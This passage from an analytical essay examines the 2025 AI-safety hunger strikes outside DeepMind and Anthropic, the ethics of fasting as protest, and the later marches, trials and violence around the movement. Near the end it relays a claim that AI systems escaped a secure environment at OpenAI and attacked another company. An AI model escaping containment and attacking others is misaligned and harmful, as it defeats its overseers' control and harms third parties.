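By that standard the strikers did moderately well. Trazzi wrote that he was watching his health and that medics near the office at King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency. He thought the strikes were "relatively safe" given their length so far. He ate when doctors told him to, which set a better example than holding out. Samin still complained that it was not very clear what would make the strikers stop.

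Shadrach's promises in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* were less reassuring. He said he had researched the physical risks and planned for emergencies, but he asked readers to trust him and not to raise specific questions. He gave a minimum of eighteen days but no maximum. He ruled out fasting to death for the time being, then wrote that he might consider it if superintelligence were more than 50% likely to arrive within a year. A reader who adopted that rule would be risking their life on their own forecast of AI progress, and people in this community disagree widely about such forecasts. Shadrach also said he wanted attention and asked for likes, shares and subscriptions, which is close to what the EA Forum commenter feared.

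Fasting in company can also make it harder to stop. Haselwarter (2024), in *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes in public*, describes how strikers' political aims can conflict with their medical needs and create dilemmas for the individual, the group and the people treating them. In *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness*, a study of a hunger strike by undocumented migrants in Belgium, a junior doctor said it was hard "to let people deteriorate", and staff struggled to treat as individuals 45 strikers who were lying side by side on mattresses. The two men fasting in London put far less pressure on each other, and Trazzi was able to stop while Sheremet carried on.

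Hiding the posts, as the EA Forum commenter wanted, might have kept some people from imitating the strikers. But it would also have hidden the objections, including Samin's, which anyone thinking of joining had good reason to read.

### Villains and blackmail

Trazzi and Samin disagreed over whether the London strike cast Hassabis as a villain. Another commenter asked whether any protest can avoid this, since every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong, and a target accused of "causing human extinction" will naturally look villainous. Samin answered that most protests attack a particular decision, whereas a hunger strike is designed to make someone look evil for letting a person suffer or die.

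Someone else saw nothing wrong in principle with portraying people as evil, since some people are. He thought there was a serious case that AI chief executives pursue status and profit and believe whatever is comfortable, when they should be checking whether their companies are building something that kills everyone. He thought Hassabis and Amodei were less likely than most to deserve this accusation, but he didn't rule it out. Samin rightly replied that a hunger strike gives the public little evidence for it. Sheremet's hunger is not evidence of how carefully Hassabis weighs risks. Criticism of Hassabis has to rest on his own conduct, such as signing the statement on extinction while continuing to compete.

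The older complaint against hunger strikes is that they are blackmail. In 2011 the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare fasted for an anti-corruption law, and after twelve days parliament adopted a compromise resolution. Bhushan recounts in *Hunger strike as free expression* that officials called this blackmail and one member of parliament called it "a dangerous precedent for a democracy". Bhushan defended the fast as a legitimate, nonviolent way for citizens to apply pressure.

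Gandhi, whom Bhushan cited in support, regarded the prison strikes of the suffragettes and Irish republicans as violent and coercive, and his own fasts as attempts to persuade fellow Indians. Trazzi's strike resembles Gandhi's fasts in one respect, since he hoped to reach DeepMind employees who already shared his concern. Reichstadter's was more coercive, because he said he would go without food until Amodei met him.

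Some philosophers defend prisoners' hunger strikes while accepting that they are coercive. Unlike a mugger, a hunger striker threatens only their own life, but this can still put pressure on prison authorities because they have a duty to keep prisoners alive. On this view, the pressure is easier to justify when it gives the authorities another reason to do what they should already be doing, such as providing medical care. It is much harder to justify for a frivolous demand, such as the better games console for which Anders Breivik, who committed a mass murder in Norway, went on hunger strike.

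Guy Aitchison, a political theorist, calls the right to hunger strike a "surrogate right to political action and participation". People in detention cannot take part in ordinary politics, so they use their bodies instead. He argues that comparing this to emotional blackmail ignores how much more power the state has than detainees do. Other defenders treat the hunger strike as resistance to oppression, or as collective self-defence against it.

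Most of this reasoning is weaker when the strikers are free and the target is a company. Anthropic had no duty to feed Reichstadter, who could eat whenever he chose, so his fast put less unfair pressure on Amodei than a prisoner's fast puts on a prison governor. But Reichstadter also needed the tactic less than a prisoner does, because he could vote, publish and lobby, and he had already tried blocking a company's doors.

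The strikers could answer that ordinary politics gives nobody a vote on what Anthropic or DeepMind builds, although everyone would bear the consequences. Reichstadter made roughly this point in his letter when he asked what gave Amodei the right to endanger other people. This is a good reason for wanting a say, and it weakens the objection that officials raised against Hazare, since no electorate chose Amodei or Hassabis. A claim of self-defence also requires that the threat be real and that the defence have some chance of working, so it depends partly on the dispute over effectiveness.

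Whether the strikes were fair pressure also depends on what the strikers demanded. The conditional pledge Trazzi sought and the meeting Reichstadter requested were the easiest demands to defend, since each was a modest response to a danger the chief executive had publicly acknowledged. Meeting the demand that Anthropic stop at once would have required far more of Amodei.

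## What changed after the strikes?

Trazzi and Samin had agreed to look back on the London strike at the end of 2025. Samin had already said it would partly change his mind if coverage with a good message went viral in the United States.

### Press coverage and DeepMind's staff

American media covered the strikes. Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, and Trazzi later pointed to The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. The three men got more press than Samin had led Trazzi to expect.

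The claim that the story went viral is much harder to support. Trazzi's list of outlets doesn't show how many people read or watched the coverage, and two of his three examples are British. The story also seems to have faded quickly. In December 2025 the San Francisco broadcaster KQED published *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest* (2025), a long article on Reichstadter's campaign against OpenAI. It did not mention that he had recently gone 30 days without food. The article did say that a stunt made national news in November, when a member of Stop AI's defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage with a basketball coach.

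The coverage also conveyed only part of the strikers' message. Under the headline of his day-nine article, Wilkins quoted Reichstadter's charge that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". The quote shows how strongly Reichstadter felt, but not the argument Samin wanted the public to hear. Business Insider's summary left out the condition in Trazzi's demand. On the available evidence, Samin had little reason to change his mind.

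Trazzi also claimed that the strike had an effect inside DeepMind. He said it had support from employees, and he reported talking with staff, including David Silver, a very senior researcher who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. But Trazzi is the main source for these conversations, and a friendly talk is weak evidence that anybody later argued for a pause inside the company. Samin had expected little more than conversations like these.

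Trazzi had expected a striker outside Anthropic to start arguments among the staff. By February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, had resigned with an open letter warning that "the world is in peril". But Sharma blamed a series of connected crises, and Morgan, who reports both the letter and the fast, does not link the two.

### The documentary

On 8 January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the strike. He described it as the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had fasted and on the strike's main impact. He referred viewers to a thread on X for events it left out.

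A film by one of the strikers is good evidence of what they intended and whom they met, but not of what DeepMind would have done without the strike. Trazzi's only recorded prediction, that the strike would be net positive, is too vague to check against a film. Trazzi's EA Forum post about the documentary drew no comments, and there is no known public reply from Samin, so their exchange ended without agreement.

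### "I think so"

Later that month Hassabis came closer to Trazzi's demand than he had during the strike. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world was willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, gives the exchange at length.

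Hassabis then described his old hope for an international version of the physics laboratory CERN, where the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together. He said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

| | What Trazzi asked for | What Hassabis said |
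|---|---|---|
| The act | State publicly that DeepMind *will* halt frontier development | He thinks he would *advocate* a pause |
| The condition | All the other major AI companies agree to halt | All the others are willing, and the world agrees on at least minimum standards |
| Who is bound | Google DeepMind | Nobody |

Hassabis showed that he was open to a pause, but he did not commit DeepMind to one. He spoke for himself, and Google's parent company Alphabet did not adopt his answer as policy. Advocating a pause differs from promising one, even though both depend on what everyone else does. Someone who advocates a pause can be overruled inside their own company, whereas a chief executive who has said that the company will halt has to either do it or break a public promise.

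Wright reported that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online. Wright thought Hassabis's statement was easy to make, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. Samin had made the same objection to the London demand four months earlier.

The strike's organisers connect Hassabis's answer with their protest. The order of events fits, and a journalist who had read about the strike might have thought to ask that question, but there is no direct evidence of a link. Neither Chang's question, as Wright quotes it, nor Hassabis's reply mentions the strikers. Hassabis said he had "been on record" about what he wanted and presented the idea as a long-held dream, which suggests he might have given the same answer without any protest.

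Hassabis's answer is weak evidence that the strike influenced him, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he would say "I think so" if the strike had influenced him, and an 80% chance if it had not. Someone who initially put the chance of influence at 50% should then raise it to about 53%. A signed pledge from DeepMind would be much better evidence, because the company would have been very unlikely to make one unprompted.

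Amodei also discussed slowing AI development on a panel with Hassabis at Davos. He said he would prefer a slower timetable but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to get. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would mostly be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. He had campaigned for limits on chip sales since before the strikes, so these remarks, too, have a simpler explanation than the hunger strike.

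### Anthropic's policy moves the other way

A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened the closest thing it had to a promise to stop on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. In the new version, Anthropic dropped this as a firm unilateral commitment and separated the precautions it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It argued that if careful developers paused while others pushed ahead, the world could end up less safe.

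The old commitment was narrower than Reichstadter's demand because it applied only if safeguards fell behind, and only until they caught up. He had asked Anthropic to stop regardless of its competitors, but when the company revised the policy five months after his fast, it cited its competitors as a reason for not promising to stop. Nothing suggests that the strike kept Anthropic from weakening the policy further, though it may have.

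Anthropic's new reasoning is at least compatible with a conditional pause, and Trazzi spent much of 2026 trying to get companies to commit to one.

### From a fast to a march

The clearest result of the London strike is Stop the AI Race, a campaign led by Trazzi. Its first march was in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, and the marchers took the demand for a conditional pledge to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. About 200 people attended by the organiser's count, or "dozens" according to one local report. The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, the AI researcher David Krueger, and the Berkeley professor Will Fithian.

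Trazzi announced a coalition of 13 groups for the second march, on 11 July, and expected about 200 people. One report put the turnout at about 400. The protesters marched on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the condition now named China, as it had in Trazzi's letter to Hassabis. The blogger Scott Alexander said about half the participants came from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centres, and he thought such a protest had to work this way.

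The link with the strike is well documented here, since the same man made the same demand in both. He changed the number of companies and people involved and the strictness of the wording. Before the July march, he argued that a chief executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it, and that campaigners needed commitments. By that standard, Hassabis's answer at Davos did not meet the original demand either.

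The fast's contribution to the turnout is less certain, since people could easily have joined the San Francisco marches without having heard of the hunger strikes. The fast gave Trazzi a story, a film and contacts, but he already had an audience from his videos, and 2026 was a good year for recruiting protesters. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a wave of demonstrations shortly before the first march, after OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the main supplier of AI services to the American military. Hundreds had marched in London outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta the week before. Morgan traces that march to Pull the Plug, a British group that wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI is used.

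### City Hall

In September 2026 the campaign changed its target. Amodei and Altman had both called for the government to intervene in the pace of frontier development, and the campaign complained that Washington had not responded. It announced a march on Thursday 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall, where it would ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. Barmann (2026), in the local news round-up *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that the march came just after Amodei endorsed a slowdown and OpenAI decided to postpone its stock market listing.

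About two dozen protesters gathered that morning, on the last day of the large technology conference Dreamforce, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). This turnout is weak evidence of a collapse in support, because the campaign had called the march at a few days' notice for a weekday morning, whereas the two larger marches were on Saturdays. Still, it shows that Trazzi could not yet draw a large crowd at short notice, even in a week when the chief executives of two leading companies were asking for a slowdown.

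The new demand also did not protect companies from falling behind their rivals, as the old one had. A pause enforced only in San Francisco would stop OpenAI and Anthropic there but let Google DeepMind continue in London. The demand makes more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government into acting than as a policy.

Amodei's and Altman's calls were closer to Samin's idea of the government stopping everyone than to Trazzi's pledge, though they asked the government only to help set the pace.

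Protest may have played some part, but both men had more pressing reasons. In August Connor Leahy, head of the campaign group ControlAI's American branch, described a recent incident in which AI systems had escaped from a secure environment at OpenAI and attacked another company. His interviewer in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* added that Anthropic had just raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Events like these affect a company's business and legal position far more directly than a hunger strike a year earlier.

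### Did the movement adopt Stop AI's methods?

One commenter had worried in 2025 that the strikes would make the public associate AI protest with Stop AI. Reichstadter soon went back to breaking the law. On 4 December 2025 police arrested him at a protest he had announced on X, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where a judge had forbidden him to go. He was in jail without bond the next day. KQED reported that he was awaiting trial on trespassing and other charges with his Stop AI co-founder Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher. The three admitted blocking OpenAI's doors and wanted to use the trial to publicise the danger of AI.

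Only Kaufmyn's case is known to have reached a verdict. When her trial opened, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that she hoped to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. She also wanted Altman to testify, but a judge had quashed his subpoena in December. About 20 Stop AI members held a press conference at City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's email.

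Reichstadter was there too. He told the reporter that he had ended his hunger strike because his "body was beginning to shut down", a more alarming account than his announcement of a change of tactics. The article describes him as affiliated with Stop AI, although the group had announced in April that it removed him in 2025. He may have kept working with its members without belonging to it.

On 9 June the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four offences, including interfering with a business and unlawful assembly. According to the District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing* (2026), police had told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August for seven days, according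 to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Other accounts give the sentence as two weeks. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) explains that the court sentenced her to 14 days minus time already served. The verdict announcement covers only Kaufmyn, and it is unclear what happened to the charges against Reichstadter.

None of this began with the hunger strikes. Kaufmyn's offence was in February 2025, seven months earlier, and Pause AI and Stop AI had split over civil disobedience in 2024. The London strike led to marches, which are more conventional. Trazzi would have been the most likely person to follow if the strikes had pulled the movement towards blockades, but he moved away from such tactics. Elliot Callender did repeat Reichstadter's tactic when he began a fast outside Anthropic in November 2026, but fasting is legal.

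The worry about association was better founded, because a member of the public could understandably see one movement. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, told Goldman that the group had taken part in the March protest. Krueger, who spoke at that march, also appeared at the press conference for Kaufmyn's trial and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action.

In late 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who thought that people shut down when they get too scared. The group began to talk about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as human extinction, and took advice from members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

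### Violence and scrutiny

Kirchner disliked the softer message. According to Morgan, he walked out of a planning meeting in November 2025, returned to ask for the group's money, and hit Hall several times in the head when he was refused. Hall said Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and one of its members warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following spring.

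The groups came under much closer scrutiny after 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of that attack and of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges.

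Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server. The group said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after receiving a firm "yes". Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Commentators disagreed about how much responsibility the movement bore. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping campaigners for regulation together with people who want to destroy technology, and thought ignoring public fears could also feed extremism. Hostility to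 AI extended well beyond these groups. Nolan (2026) wrote that week in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* that the public backlash had been growing for some time.

Weiss-Blatt criticizes how activists talk about extinction. The hunger strikers talked about it too, so her criticism applies to them as much as to anyone else who shares their forecast. But it is no reason to blame the strikes for the attack. Moreno-Gama joined Pause AI's server about two years before his arrest, well over a year before the hunger strike outside Anthropic began, and no evidence connects him or Kirchner's outburst to the strikes.
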